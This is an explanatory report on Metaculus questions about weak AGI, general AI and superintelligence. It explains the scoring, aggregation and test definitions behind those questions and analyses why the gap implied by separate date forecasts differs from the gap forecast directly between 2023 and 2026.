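# Metaculus forecasts of the time from AGI to superintelligence: the gap implied by separate dates and the gap forecast directly

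## The Metaculus questions and how their forecasts are made

Metaculus is a forecasting site where anyone can register and put probabilities on future events. Some of its best-known questions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do the range of mental work people can. On one question, users forecast when the first "weakly general" AI will arrive. On a second, they forecast when the first "general" AI, which must pass harder tests, will arrive. On a third, they forecast how many months will separate weak AGI from the first superintelligent AI, a system well beyond human ability.

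On 26 October 2026, the combined forecasts on Metaculus were 3 September 2027 for weak AGI and 8 November 2030 for general AI, 38 months apart. Users who forecast the time from AGI to superintelligence directly put it at 28.1 months. That is surprisingly short, because superintelligence looks harder to reach than general AI and so ought to take longer.

Each Metaculus forecast comes from a procedure with several steps, some of which can make forecasts diverge. A difference between the gap implied by separate dates and the gap forecast directly may therefore not be a contradiction.

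### What a forecaster enters, and for what reward

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin created Metaculus. Like a prediction market, it pools the views of many people, but its users buy no shares and stake no money. They compete for places on accuracy leaderboards, for medals and, in some tournaments, for cash prizes. Many also take part because they want to be right and enjoy the work, according to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*.

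In a market, a trader who spots two prices that cannot both be right can buy one contract and sell the other, and such trades push the prices back into line. Metaculus users have nothing to trade, so someone who notices that two community forecasts conflict can only change their own forecasts or argue in the comments. The conflict lasts until enough other users change theirs.

On a Metaculus question about a date or a number, a user enters a probability distribution by dragging a slider to shape a bell curve over the range of possible answers. To express a more complicated view, the user can add more curves and choose how much weight each gets. The area under the resulting curve between any two dates is the probability the user gives to the event happening between them. If the range has an open end, the user can also assign probability beyond it, but cannot specify how far beyond.

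Once the answer is known, Metaculus resolves the question and scores everyone who forecast. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the score on a continuous question is the natural logarithm of the forecaster's probability density at the true answer, ln f(x), so a higher density there gives a higher score. If the answer lies outside the question's range, the score depends only on the total probability the forecaster placed beyond that end of the range.

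Mathematicians call such a rule proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting what they believe. Metaculus illustrates this with a fair die. A forecaster who gives the true chance of a six, about 17%, averages −0.45 points under the logarithmic rule. A forecast of 5% averages −0.54, and a forecast of 30% averages −0.51.

The scoring rewards honesty on each question separately, and a user gets no extra points for keeping two answers consistent. It also gives users little incentive to update old forecasts on very long questions, because Metaculus averages each score over the whole period from the question's opening to its scheduled close and counts any time left after an early resolution as zero. The weak-AGI question opened in January 2020 and closes in 2200. If it resolved in September 2027, about 4% of that period would have passed. A user who had held the best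 possible Baseline score for a continuous question (+183, measured against a flat distribution) since the first day would receive about 8 points.

### Median, quartiles and tail

The community forecast on a question combines the forecasts of Metaculus users. It is also a distribution, which Metaculus summarizes in a few figures. The median has half of the probability on each side. The middle half of the probability lies between the lower and upper quartiles, with a quarter below the lower one and a quarter above the upper one. The tail is the probability on extreme values, including any beyond an open end of the range.

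In a July 2025 copy of Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), the median forecast of the wait for superintelligence was 29.9 months, and the quartiles were 8.2 and 120 months. The question's range ran from 0.033 months, about one day, to 600 months, or fifty years. Users had put 1.2% of the probability below that range and 12.1% above it.

The distribution is very lopsided. From the lower quartile to the median is 22 months, and from the median to the upper quartile is 90. The average wait must therefore be far longer than the median wait. Nobody can compute it exactly, because the 12.1% has no shape beyond fifty years, but a floor is easy to find by moving all the probability in each band to the band's lower edge:

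0.121 × 600 + 0.129 × 120 + 0.25 × 29.9 + 0.25 × 8.2 ≈ 98 months

Even on that conservative assumption, the average is more than three times the headline figure. In *Metaculus and medians*, an essayist criticized the same effect in a pair of questions about the 2022 monkeypox outbreak. Metaculus displayed a median of about 248,000 infections, which the essayist thought was four to seven times too low for a headline figure. This criticism matters to anyone planning for total harm, because rare large outbreaks cause most of it, but it matters less to someone who wants to know by when an event is as likely as not to have happened, which is how a forecast date is usually read. Still, "28 months" is easy to read as "two or three years, give or take", and the underlying forecast is much more uncertain than that.

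In the copy of 26 October 2026, the lower quartile for weak AGI was 23 September 2026, so users had put at least a quarter of the probability on dates already past. Some may have believed that a qualifying system already existed. The answer to a date question like this one is the date on which a system met the criteria, and Metaculus may establish that only later. Other forecasts may be old.

### How many forecasts become one

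Metaculus' *FAQ* explains how the site combines forecasts. Metaculus keeps only each user's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives the newer ones more weight. In the familiar form of this rule, the weight of forecast number n is proportional to e^√n, where n = 1 is the oldest. The aim is a combined forecast that changes when opinion shifts but changes little because of a few outliers.

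Under that formula, the newest 25 or so of the 357 standing forecasts on the gap question would carry half of the total weight. On the weak-AGI question, which has about 1,800 forecasts, fewer than 60 would. The number of forecasters shown beside a community forecast is therefore a poor guide to how many people are influencing it at a given moment.

On a yes-or-no question the community forecast is the weighted median of the users' probabilities. On date and number questions the median comes in at the end. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024), a study of Metaculus forecasts, describes the combined curve as a weighted sum of all the individual curves:

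f(x) = π₁f₁(x) + π₂f₂(x) + … + π_M f_M(x)

Here M is the number of forecasters, f_m is the curve that forecaster m entered, and π_m is that forecaster's weight. The study allows weights to depend on both past accuracy and recency, but the Metaculus community forecast uses only recency. Metaculus used to publish a separate forecast that took track records into account, but deprecated it in November 2024.

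Because the community forecast adds users' curves together, its median may not be the typical opinion. Suppose half the weight belongs to users who expect superintelligence within a year of weak AGI, and the other half to users who expect it to take at least ten years. The combined curve then has two humps, and its median falls somewhere between one and ten years, when neither group expects superintelligence to arrive. A community median of 28 months may come from many users who expect a gap of about 28 months, or from a split between users who expect almost no gap and users who expect one of decades.

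Old forecasts lose weight only as newer ones arrive. A user whose view has not changed can restore a forecast's weight by pressing a button to reaffirm it. Metaculus' *now you can reaffirm your predictions* recommends doing this to improve the aggregates. Metaculus also withdraws forecasts that a user has neither updated nor reaffirmed, by default after 10% of the question's lifetime. That is 18 years for the weak-AGI question and nearly 13 for the gap question, so under the default setting no forecast on either could have expired by October 2026.

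### The four questions

Four Metaculus questions are relevant to the comparison. Anthony (2020) posted the weak-AGI question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*. The general-AI question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), followed seven months later. casens (2021) added the gap question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, which concerns the months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. The older oracle-gap question, Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), concerns the months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent "oracle", a system that answers questions.

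| Question | Number | Opened | Closes | Unit and permitted range | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-AGI | 3479 | 18 January 2020 | 1 January 2200 | a date | about 1,800 (October 2026) |
| Oracle-gap | 4123 | 5 May 2020 | 1 January 2200 | 0.033 to 360 months, open at both ends | 240 (October 2025) |
| General-AI | 5121 | 23 August 2020 | 24 December 2199 | a date up to 25 December 2199, open above | about 1,900 (October 2026) |
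| Gap | 9062 | 30 December 2021 | 1 January 2150 | 0.033 to 600 months, open at both ends | 357 (October 2026) |

The two date questions have about five times as many forecasters as the gap question. The two questions answered in months have different upper limits: thirty years for the oracle-gap question and fifty for the gap question, which covers superintelligent AI in general. In March 2025 users had put a 14.6% probability on the oracle gap being longer than thirty years, which is not directly comparable with the probability above fifty years on the gap question.

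Small changes in any of these figures mean little. The median on the oracle-gap question was 22.4 months on 28 October 2025 and 21.2 months two days later, with one fewer forecaster. A ten-month difference between two readings means more, but it is still small compared with the uncertainty, given how far apart the quartiles are.

Metaculus has tools for keeping related forecasts consistent. It can group several questions on one page, which makes it easier for users to see when their answers conflict, but the date questions and the gap question are on separate pages. It also offers conditional pairs, where users forecast one event twice, once assuming that another event happens and once assuming that it does not, but these work only for yes-or-no questions. Neither tool lets users give a joint distribution of two dates, which would show what later date they expect for each possible earlier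 date.

### The missing question, and two definitions

The cleanest test of the puzzle would be a question asking for the date of the first superintelligent AI in the same way as the questions on weak and general AI. Subtracting the weak-AGI date from that forecast would give a figure with the same two endpoints as the gap question. No such question has come to light. The October 2026 list from Metaculus has the two AGI dates, the gap question, a question on when a crash programme to build AGI might begin, and many questions about the world five years after AGI, such as its population and inequality, but none on the date of superintelligence.

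The most likely other place for a question on the date of superintelligence is a series that *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) announced in June 2025. The series tests the claims of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-writers in which AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027 and go on to become superintelligent. The announcement covers milestones in AI capabilities, the race between the United States and China, and government oversight. It mentions no question on the date of superintelligence, but it doesn't list the individual questions, so the series may include one.

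Because Metaculus has no question on the date of superintelligence, this report uses the general-AI date instead. The implied gap is the number of months from the median date on the weak-AGI question to the median date on the general-AI question. The stated gap is the community median on the gap question. In October 2026 the implied gap was 38 months and the stated gap was 28 months.

The implied gap is the difference between two median dates, not a number that forecasters entered. The median of a difference between two dates need not equal the difference between their medians, so even a perfectly consistent crowd could produce an implied gap that differs somewhat from its direct forecast. Using the general AI date as a stand-in for the superintelligence date makes the discrepancy harder to explain. If superintelligence cannot come before general AI, anyone's expected wait for superintelligence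 must be at least as long as their expected wait for general AI. A proper superintelligence date would then push the implied gap up from 38 months, further from the direct forecast of 28 months.

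## What each question counts as weak AGI, general AI and superintelligence

Metaculus defines weak AGI and general AI by lists of tests, and superintelligence by comparison with the best humans. If every system that meets the definition of superintelligence could also pass the tests for general AI, superintelligence cannot come before general AI. Whether this condition holds depends on the exact wording of the definitions.

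### The tests for weak AGI and general AI

A system must pass four tests to count as weak AGI and four different tests to count as general AI. Leong quotes both lists in *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong.

| | Weak AGI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes text, images and audio files |
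| Language and knowledge | Score at least 90% on a robust Winograd-type test | Average at least 90% across the subjects of the MMLU exam |
| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015–2020, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS collection, with one attempt at each |
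| Action | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, on the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people |

In a Turing test, judges talk to a human and a machine and try to work out which is which. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that is no longer held, offered a silver medal for a program that judges could not tell from a person in typed conversation. Nobody ever won that medal. In the adversarial version for general AI, the judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the human contestants. One success in a well-designed test of this kind is enough.

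A Winograd question tests whether a reader can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to know something about trophies and suitcases to see what "it" means. MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built, is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. APPS is a collection of programming problems, and a solution counts only if it passes every check.

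For both questions, one "unified" system has to pass the whole list of tests. This rule is meant to exclude a bundle of separate programs, each specialised in one test. A weak AGI should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or report its progress during the game. A general AI should be able to do the same on an exam question or while building the car. The weak-AGI tests are meant to be easy for a typical college-educated person, while the general-AI tests need only be possible for at least some humans.

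Metaculus has changed the general-AI tests at least once. The knowledge test used to require at least 75% in every MMLU subject as well as the 90% average. Ånestrand (2025) quoted that requirement in *Forecasting AGI* on 4 February 2025, but it is missing from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, a copy of the page from 26 February 2026. The change makes general AI slightly easier to reach, because a system with a high enough average can now pass despite a weak subject. It probably moved the forecast date very little. Ånestrand thought AI was furthest from passing the robotics and programming tests, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had already averaged 88.7% on MMLU.

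Metaculus can settle the general-AI question in three ways, according to a copy of it on the play-money prediction site Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*: someone demonstrates a system passing all four tests, the developers state confidently and credibly that an existing system could pass them, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decides by majority vote. Whichever happens first settles the question, but the answer is the date on which someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if that was earlier.

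### The definition of superintelligence

For the gap question, an AI is superintelligent if it can match or surpass the best humans in the field at any task humans could do in 2021. Examples include competing in the top ranks of physical sports and e-sports, cooking and serving food, giving psychotherapy, making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize, creating original art and designing AI systems. Grilo (2025) quotes this definition in the comments on *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*.

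The AI also qualifies if it can design sub-agents that do all this, such as one robot that beats professional footballers and another that performs brain surgery. It doesn't need every skill in advance, as long as it could learn or invent the ability to do any given task in less than seven days, with internet access and computing resources like those of other AIs of its time. Metaculus will rely on a broad consensus in the media and among historians, so no particular test is required.

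In a post comparing the gap question with the two date questions, Leong reported that the gap question used "the same definition of strong AI" as the general-AI question. If so, the gap would end when a system had built a model car and passed three other tests, a much lower standard than the one Grilo quoted.

Grilo's version is very probably correct, because he quoted the text, whereas Leong only summarised it. The definition compares AI with what humans could do in 2021 and with that year's Nobel prizes, which fits a question that opened at the end of 2021 but would be odd in a later rewrite. A November 2024 copy of the gap question on Metaculus also has tags for the Nobel Prize and for RoboCup, a robot football tournament, neither of which relates to the general-AI tests. No edit history for the gap question has been found, so Metaculus may have replaced one definition with another between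 the two posts, but a mix-up is more likely. People often call the general-AI question the "strong AGI" question, and Leong may have assumed that the AI at the end of the gap was the same thing.

Under Leong's reading, the gap question would measure the same interval as the difference between the two dates, so the results should roughly agree. Under Grilo's reading, the gap question measures a longer interval, so its forecast should be longer.

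People disagree about how close general AI would be to superintelligence. Matuschak thought the general-AI criteria sounded more like "a weak ASI", or artificial superintelligence, than AGI. Ånestrand warned that a system could pass all the tests and still not work independently enough to replace human workers. In Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the system that settles the general-AI question will not deserve to be called AGI, though very little play money was at stake.

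The definitions support the lower view of general AI. A robot would need far more ability to play in a top football team than to build a model car from instructions, and an AI would need far more to make discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize than to answer exam questions. These differences in ability don't necessarily imply a long gap in time.

The oracle-gap question, which Matthew_Barnett posted on Metaculus, has a different endpoint, a superintelligent oracle. Its exact criteria have not been found, but a system that only answers questions would not need to build a model car or play football, so it could exist before general AI as Metaculus defines it. A short forecast for the oracle therefore doesn't conflict with a longer one for general AI.

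### Can superintelligence come before general AI?

Let W, G and S be the dates of weak AGI, general AI and superintelligence. The argument that the wait for superintelligence must be at least as long as the wait for general AI has three steps:

1. A superintelligence could pass every general-AI test.
2. So general AI arrives no later than superintelligence: G ≤ S.
3. So the wait from weak AGI to superintelligence is at least as long as the wait from weak AGI to general AI: S − W ≥ G − W.

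The argument holds within any one possible future. Medians, which summarize many, need not obey the inequality as neatly.

The first step is nearly true by definition, because Metaculus chose general-AI tests that at least some humans can pass, and a superintelligence can do whatever humans can. No single person is likely to average 90% across all 57 MMLU subjects, but a superintelligence has to match the best humans in each field, such as a law professor in law and a physicist in physics. The seven-day rule allows only a trivial exception, since a new superintelligence might need up to a week to learn to build the car, and general AI could then come a few days after superintelligence.

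The definitions are harder to apply to a system that relies on sub-agents. Suppose the first superintelligence mainly designs other machines. If asked to build a model car, it designs a robot that does only that, and if asked to write software, it designs a separate programming agent. It would meet the definition of superintelligence, but a strict judge might consider it the kind of bundle of specialised parts that the general-AI question excludes.

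Such a ruling seems unlikely. Metaculus requires only that a unified system be integrated enough to discuss its answers and its work, and a designer that received reports from its robot could do that. Many people in 2021 could take an exam, build a model and discuss both, so a superintelligence able to create a specialist for every human job could very probably create one agent that does all three.

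A capable system might also never take the tests. In a discussion of the Manifold question *In what year will we have AGI*, one commenter doubted that anyone would ever run a Turing test elaborate enough to assess a machine fairly. Developers also stop using old tests. Ånestrand noted in 2025 that most of the best models had no results on either MMLU or APPS. If general AI counted only once someone had run all four tests, its recorded date could easily fall after that of superintelligence.

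The developer's statement and the committee vote largely solve this problem. It would be easy to convince three committee members that an AI able to outplay professional footballers and win Nobel prizes could also assemble a model Ferrari. A slow committee would not make the date later either, because the date used is that of the system's first public description.

Secrecy is a bigger problem, because the titles of both date questions specify a system that someone has "devised, tested, and publicly announced", while the gap question is about when weak AGI and superintelligence are "created". Suppose a company creates a superintelligence in January 2030 and hides it until July, and nobody has announced a general AI before then. Superintelligence would be dated to January under the gap question, six months before the July date for general AI under its date question.

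This could explain part of the discrepancy, but only under unusual assumptions. For secrecy alone to account for the ten-month difference between the stated and implied gaps, users would have to expect the first publicly known general AI to be a superintelligence that its developers had hidden for about ten months. They would also have to expect much less secrecy about weak AGI. If developers hid weak AGI for ten months too, the gap question would count from ten months before its announcement, and the two delays would cancel out.

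Developers may have little reason to make their best systems learn Montezuma's Revenge, the old Atari game used in one of the weak-AGI tests. Metaculus might therefore record weak AGI long after AI has surpassed it in every other way, possibly even after superintelligence. Matuschak thought a specially trained version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could already pass the other three tests, but GPT-4 ran too slowly to play the game in real time. The weak-AGI question was still open on Metaculus on 26 October 2026.

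A delay in completing the game would not affect the argument. A later date for weak AGI reduces the waits from weak AGI to general AI and to superintelligence by the same amount, so the wait for superintelligence is still the greater of the two. Suppose general AI arrives in 2030 and superintelligence in 2032. If weak AGI arrives in 2028, the waits are two and four years. If weak AGI doesn't arrive until 2033 because nobody has completed the game, they are minus three and minus one.

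Users cannot enter a negative number of years on the gap question, but they can put probability below the bottom of its scale. They had put only 2.1% there in November 2024, and even less by July 2025, so they seem to think it unlikely that superintelligence will come first. Even if they thought it more likely, the lack of negative numbers would not distort the median, because a wait of minus three years and a wait of one hour both count as probability below the median.

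### When does the clock start?

The argument fails if the implied gap and the stated gap start from different dates for weak AGI. Leong was unsure which definition of weak AGI the gap question used. According to fergusq, a commenter on Grilo's post, the question refers to the definition in the weak-AGI question, and Grilo did not dispute this. So, formally, both gaps should start from the same date.

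In January 2026 fergusq and Grilo argued over whether that definition was clear enough to use. fergusq, who at first had the wrong Metaculus question in mind for the bet, objected that a system could pass all the AGI tests and plainly not be a general intelligence. The worry is reasonable, because the rule about unified systems doesn't stop a developer from training one network on exactly those four tasks. Metaculus might then declare AGI too early, or it might never settle the question because the criteria are unclear.

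Grilo agreed with these criticisms of the AGI tests but replied that his bet was about superintelligence, whose definition requires a very high level of intelligence and generality. fergusq accepted the correction but said that the gap question was still poorly defined because it depended on the definition of weak AGI. Grilo answered that his bet depended only on when superintelligence arrived, not on when weak AGI did.

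fergusq then pointed out that Grilo had tied the bet to the Metaculus question resolving without ambiguity. Superintelligence could arrive and Metaculus could still be unable to say how many months it had taken, because nobody could agree when weak AGI had arrived. Grilo replied that in that case no money would change hands. The ambiguity made the bet less valuable to both sides but favoured neither, and larger stakes could make up for it.

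That is a good defence of the bet but not of the gap forecast. Someone betting on the date of superintelligence can call the bet off if the starting date is unclear. But a number of months from weak AGI to superintelligence has no meaning without a starting date, and if people disagree about when weak AGI arrived, their answers will differ by the same number of months.

The weak-AGI tests leave plenty of room for such disagreement. A system could get every SAT question right and still fail because its developers had trained it on ten or more SAT exams. Discussing the Manifold question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one commenter suspected that all current language models had seen SAT questions in training, and thought no developer would remove them just to satisfy Metaculus. Because the rule concerns how a system was trained and not how able it is, a strict judge could refuse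 to call even a superintelligence a weak AGI.

The rule about Montezuma's Revenge can also be read in two ways, so people could disagree about whether a system that finishes the game counts as weak AGI. Matuschak assumed that the system had to play at normal speed. But the text allows "the equivalent of" less than 100 hours of real-time play, which sounds more like a limit on practice. On that reading, a slow system could pass if it learned from little experience.

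A forecaster who answers the gap question with a more impressive starting point in mind will count from a later date and give a shorter gap. The title's "(weak) AGI" may encourage this, since a reader who overlooks the bracketed word will think of AGI in general. Counting back 28.1 months from the median date for general AI, as of October 2026, gives early July 2028, about ten months after the median date for weak AGI. The two forecasts would agree if users had a starting point around then in mind and expected superintelligence to arrive at the same time as general AI. If they expected superintelligence a year after general AI, the starting point would have to be July 2029.

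A looser idea of weak AGI has the opposite effect and makes the gap longer. Matuschak called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI". Someone who counted from its release in March 2023 and predicted a gap of 28.1 months would have expected superintelligence by July 2025. In October 2026, that person would have to give a gap of more than 43 months, even if superintelligence were about to arrive. Confusion about the starting point can therefore explain a short stated gap only if forecasters tend to imagine something more advanced than weak AGI, which depends partly on how many of them read the criteria.

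## The two readings side by side, 2023 to 2026

People had noticed the mismatch by early 2023, when someone on a discussion forum was puzzled that Metaculus users expected the first general AI in 2038, eleven years after weak AGI, but superintelligence only about ten months after the first AGI. Another person replied that the forecasts were inconsistent and that people had already pointed this out at least twice, without effect.

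The forecast of 2038 helps to date the exchange. The median for general AI was 2040 on 31 October 2022 and had fallen to October 2031 by the time The Decoder published *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026*, some time after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. A median of 2038 probably belongs to the months in between. Forecasts were moving fast, and the median had been mid-2057 only a year before the Decoder article. The title of *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10*, a forum post probably from around the same time, implies a gap of about eight years.

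The source of the ten-month figure is harder to identify, because two Metaculus questions concern the wait for a superintelligence. Every later reading of the gap question lies between 25.8 and 48 months. An earlier reading may have been 41 months. *Superintelligence*, an index of passages from the blog Astral Codex Ten, includes a remark, apparently based on Metaculus and probably from 2022, that superintelligence would arrive 41 months after an earlier milestone. The oracle-gap question has had lower readings, from 19 to 23 months, so the puzzled forum user may have been quoting that one. If so, there was no contradiction, since an oracle could well exist before general AI. The difference between eleven years and ten months is the largest version of the mismatch, but also the least reliable.

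In *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, Leong compared the right pair of forecasts. The median dates were then 14 April 2026 for weak AGI and 26 January 2031 for general AI. Those dates are 57 months apart, but the median forecast on the gap question was 25.82 months. Leong asked whether the forecasts were inconsistent or the questions differed in some important way. The post probably dates from 2023 or early 2024, because its weak-AGI median is close to the January 2026 median in the Decoder article, and the median had moved to 2028 by September 2024.

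### The forecasts since 2023

The table gives the median dates, the implied and stated gaps in months, the difference between the gaps, and the ratio of the implied gap to the stated one. An asterisk marks a row that combines forecasts from different dates.

| Date of forecasts | Weak AGI | General AI | Implied gap | Stated gap | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 2027 | 2038 | 132 | 10 (perhaps the oracle gap) | 122 | 13 |
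| 2023, after March | January 2026 | October 2031 | 69 | – | – | – |
| 2023 or early 2024 | 14 April 2026 | 26 January 2031 | 57 | 25.8 | 31 | 2.2 |
| November 2024* | 2 October 2027 | 29 November 2031 | 50 | 42.2 | 8 | 1.2 |
| Winter 2024–25* | 11 December 2026 | 4 April 2030 | 40 | 42.2 | −2 | 0.9 |
| June–July 2025* | 3 February 2027 | July 2033 | 77 | 29.9 | 47 | 2.6 |
| July–August 2025* | 2 May 2027 | July 2032 | 62 | 29.9 | 32 | 2.1 |
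| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 68 | 32.8 | 35 | 2.1 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | 56 | – | – | – |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 | 50 | – | – | – |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 38 | 28.1 | 10 | 1.4 |

The most reliable rows are Leong's, the one for 30 October 2025, and the latest, because all three forecasts in each come from one place at one time. The October 2025 forecasts all appeared on the page of Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). In a slightly later copy from Metaculus, with three more comments on the weak-AGI question, the two dates were 69 months apart, so the 68-month gap on 30 October was not a one-day anomaly.

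The latest copy of Metaculus' list of AGI questions carries two dates, 26 July and 26 October 2026. October is much more likely, because another copy from 26 July had quite different medians, August 2028 and October 2032, and the weak-AGI question had gained 65 comments since 20 June, more than in the previous seven months.

The mixed rows combine readings taken on different days. For June–July 2025, both forecast dates come from the related questions listed on the page of an older Metaculus question, *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020). The copy of that page probably dates from 26 June 2025, eight days before the reading of 29.9 months on the gap question. In the next row, the weak-AGI median is from 18 July and the general-AI median is from 9 August, so the implied gap itself combines forecasts from different days.

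The general-AI median in the November 2024 row is the least reliably dated. It comes from a copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised* labelled October 2025, but that copy shows only 1,421 forecasters, fewer than the 1,499 in February 2025, so it must be older than its label. A similarly mislabelled copy of Metaculus's weak-AGI question shows a median of 12 November 2027, between that question's medians from September and late November 2024, which suggests that both copies date from autumn 2024. Using the 12 November date instead of 2 October would shorten the implied gap by only about a month.

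### A brief agreement

Subtracting the dates has not always given a longer gap than asking directly. In September 2024, according to Metaculus, the directly forecast gap was 48 months and the median date for weak AGI was 13 April 2028. That autumn's median date for general AI was 43 months later, so the direct forecast was longer, as it should be if superintelligence is harder to reach than general AI.

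By late November the stated gap had fallen to 42.2 months. The forecast date for weak AGI had also moved earlier, which widened the implied gap to 50 months. Over the winter the dates for weak AGI and general AI both moved earlier. The median for weak AGI was 11 December 2026 in a copy from Metaculus dated 21 December 2024, and the median for general AI was 4 April 2030 by 22 February 2025. Those medians are 40 months apart, about two months less than the stated gap in November.

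The two gaps may have matched less closely in February 2025 than they appear to, because the stated gap has no readings between November 2024, when it was 42.2 months, and July 2025, when it was 29.9. If it had already fallen to 29.9 by February, the implied gap would have been about ten months longer than the stated one. That difference would be about the same as in October 2026 and far smaller than the 47 months of the following summer.

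A satisfactory explanation of the mismatch has to account for winter 2024–25. Users answering the gap question may start counting from something more impressive than weak AGI. If they also expect superintelligence to arrive together with general AI, their starting point is the general-AI median minus the stated gap. That winter's figures put the starting point in September 2026, slightly before the median for weak AGI. The October 2025 figures put it in September 2030, nearly three years after weak AGI, and the October 2026 figures put it only ten months after.

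Nothing suggests that users' idea of AGI changed that much and then mostly changed back. Misreading the question could still explain part of the difference, but a steady misreading would not make the mismatch disappear one winter and return by the next summer, so something else must have changed.

### Which forecasts moved

The disagreement has shrunk twice since Leong's post, for different reasons.

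The difference first narrowed between the post and November 2024, from 31 months to 8. The stated gap rose by 16 months and the implied gap fell by 7, so most of the narrowing came from changed forecasts on the gap question. Both date medians moved later during this period, weak AGI by about a year and a half and general AI by ten months.

By the summer of 2025 the difference was 47 months, larger than in Leong's post. The median for weak AGI had moved by less than two months since the winter, but the median for general AI had moved from April 2030 to July 2033. Users forecasting the gap directly shortened their forecast by about a year. This is odd because, if superintelligence cannot come before general AI, a longer wait for general AI is a reason to expect a longer wait for superintelligence too.

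The second narrowing was between October 2025 and October 2026, when the difference fell from 35 months to 10. Nearly all of it came from the general-AI median, which moved two years and seven months earlier, while the weak-AGI median moved only about six weeks earlier. The stated gap also fell, by almost five months, which limited the narrowing. If it had stayed at 32.8 months, the difference would have fallen to about five months.

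The changes behind those totals were not steady. Until July 2026 the gap between the dates narrowed as weak AGI moved ten months later, to August 2028, and general AI moved eight months earlier, to October 2032. Between July and October both dates moved earlier, weak AGI by nearly a year and general AI by nearly two. A second-hand report from early 2026 gives an implied gap of about 52 months and a directly forecast gap of 34.5 months. Those figures would roughly fit this sequence, but they deserve little weight without a Metaculus page to confirm them.

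The upper quartile of the general-AI forecast changed much more than the lower quartile. On 30 October 2025 the quartiles were 13 October 2028 and June 2045. A year later they were 26 March 2028 and October 2036, so the upper quartile was almost nine years earlier and the lower one less than seven months earlier. The upper quartile had also moved more between February and October 2025, when it went from April 2038 to June 2045, about seven years, while the lower one moved by two years.

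The early end of the forecast for general AI's arrival changed relatively little over these two years, while the late end changed much more and the median moved with it. On the gap question, the upper quartile fell from 135 months to 117 over the last year, and the lower quartile fell from 9.5 months to 8.5.

Since Leong's post, the implied gap has ranged from 38 to 77 months, and the stated gap from 25.8 to 48. The implied gap has moved by more months, but the highest value of each is about twice its lowest, so the stated gap has varied almost as much in proportion to its size.

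The ten-month difference that remained between the implied and stated gaps in October 2026 is larger than day-to-day noise. Between 28 and 30 October 2025, the weak-AGI median moved by 20 days and the stated gap by 0.2 months. But the forecasts can move much further over a season. The implied gap fell by 12 months between July and October 2026, and another change of that size would either remove the difference or roughly double it, depending on the direction. The differences of 35 months in October 2025 and 31 months in Leong's post would be much harder to attribute to timing.

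### Superintelligence before general AI

The disagreement is easiest to see as a pair of dates. Adding the stated gap to the median date for weak AGI gives a rough date for superintelligence, though medians do not add exactly. For October 2026:

3 September 2027 + 28.1 months ≈ 6 January 2030

The median for general AI was 8 November 2030, ten months later. Taken literally, the two dates mean that an AI able to outplay professional footballers and do research worthy of a Nobel prize would arrive in January 2030, before one able to assemble a model Ferrari and pass three other tests.

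The same sum for 30 October 2025 puts superintelligence in July 2030 and general AI in June 2033. For Leong's post, it puts superintelligence in June 2028 and general AI in January 2031. In the summer of 2025 the dates were almost four years apart, with superintelligence in July 2029 and general AI in July 2033. The dates fall in a possible order, with general AI first, only on the figures from September 2024 and winter 2024–25. The September figures put general AI in November 2031 and superintelligence about five months later, and the winter figures put general AI in April 2030 and superintelligence two months later.

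Secrecy might conceivably explain ten months, but not the larger of these differences. For secrecy to explain the October 2025 forecasts, users would have to expect developers to hide a superintelligence for nearly three years while no other company announced even a general AI.

The superintelligence dates obtained by addition have been fairly stable since the winter of 2024–25, staying between July 2029 and July 2030. Over the same period, the median date for general AI moved from April 2030 to July 2033 and back to November 2030. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the superintelligence date moved by only six months, while the general AI median moved towards it by two years and seven months.

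That could favour the shorter forecasts, since the users who expected a later general AI, or those who replaced them, moved most of the way to the earlier date. But none of these events has happened, so nobody knows which forecast was better. The stability is also recent, as the derived date was June 2028 on Leong's figures and April 2032 on those of September 2024. Since then, changes in the weak-AGI date and the stated gap have partly cancelled out, which may be luck.

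### The forecasts for an oracle

The oracle-gap question adds a milestone that should be easier to reach than superintelligence in general. Its median has been much steadier than that of the stated gap. The oracle-gap median was 20.8 months in September 2024, 19.7 in November 2024, 19.1 in February 2025 and, according to Metaculus, 22.4 on 28 October 2025.

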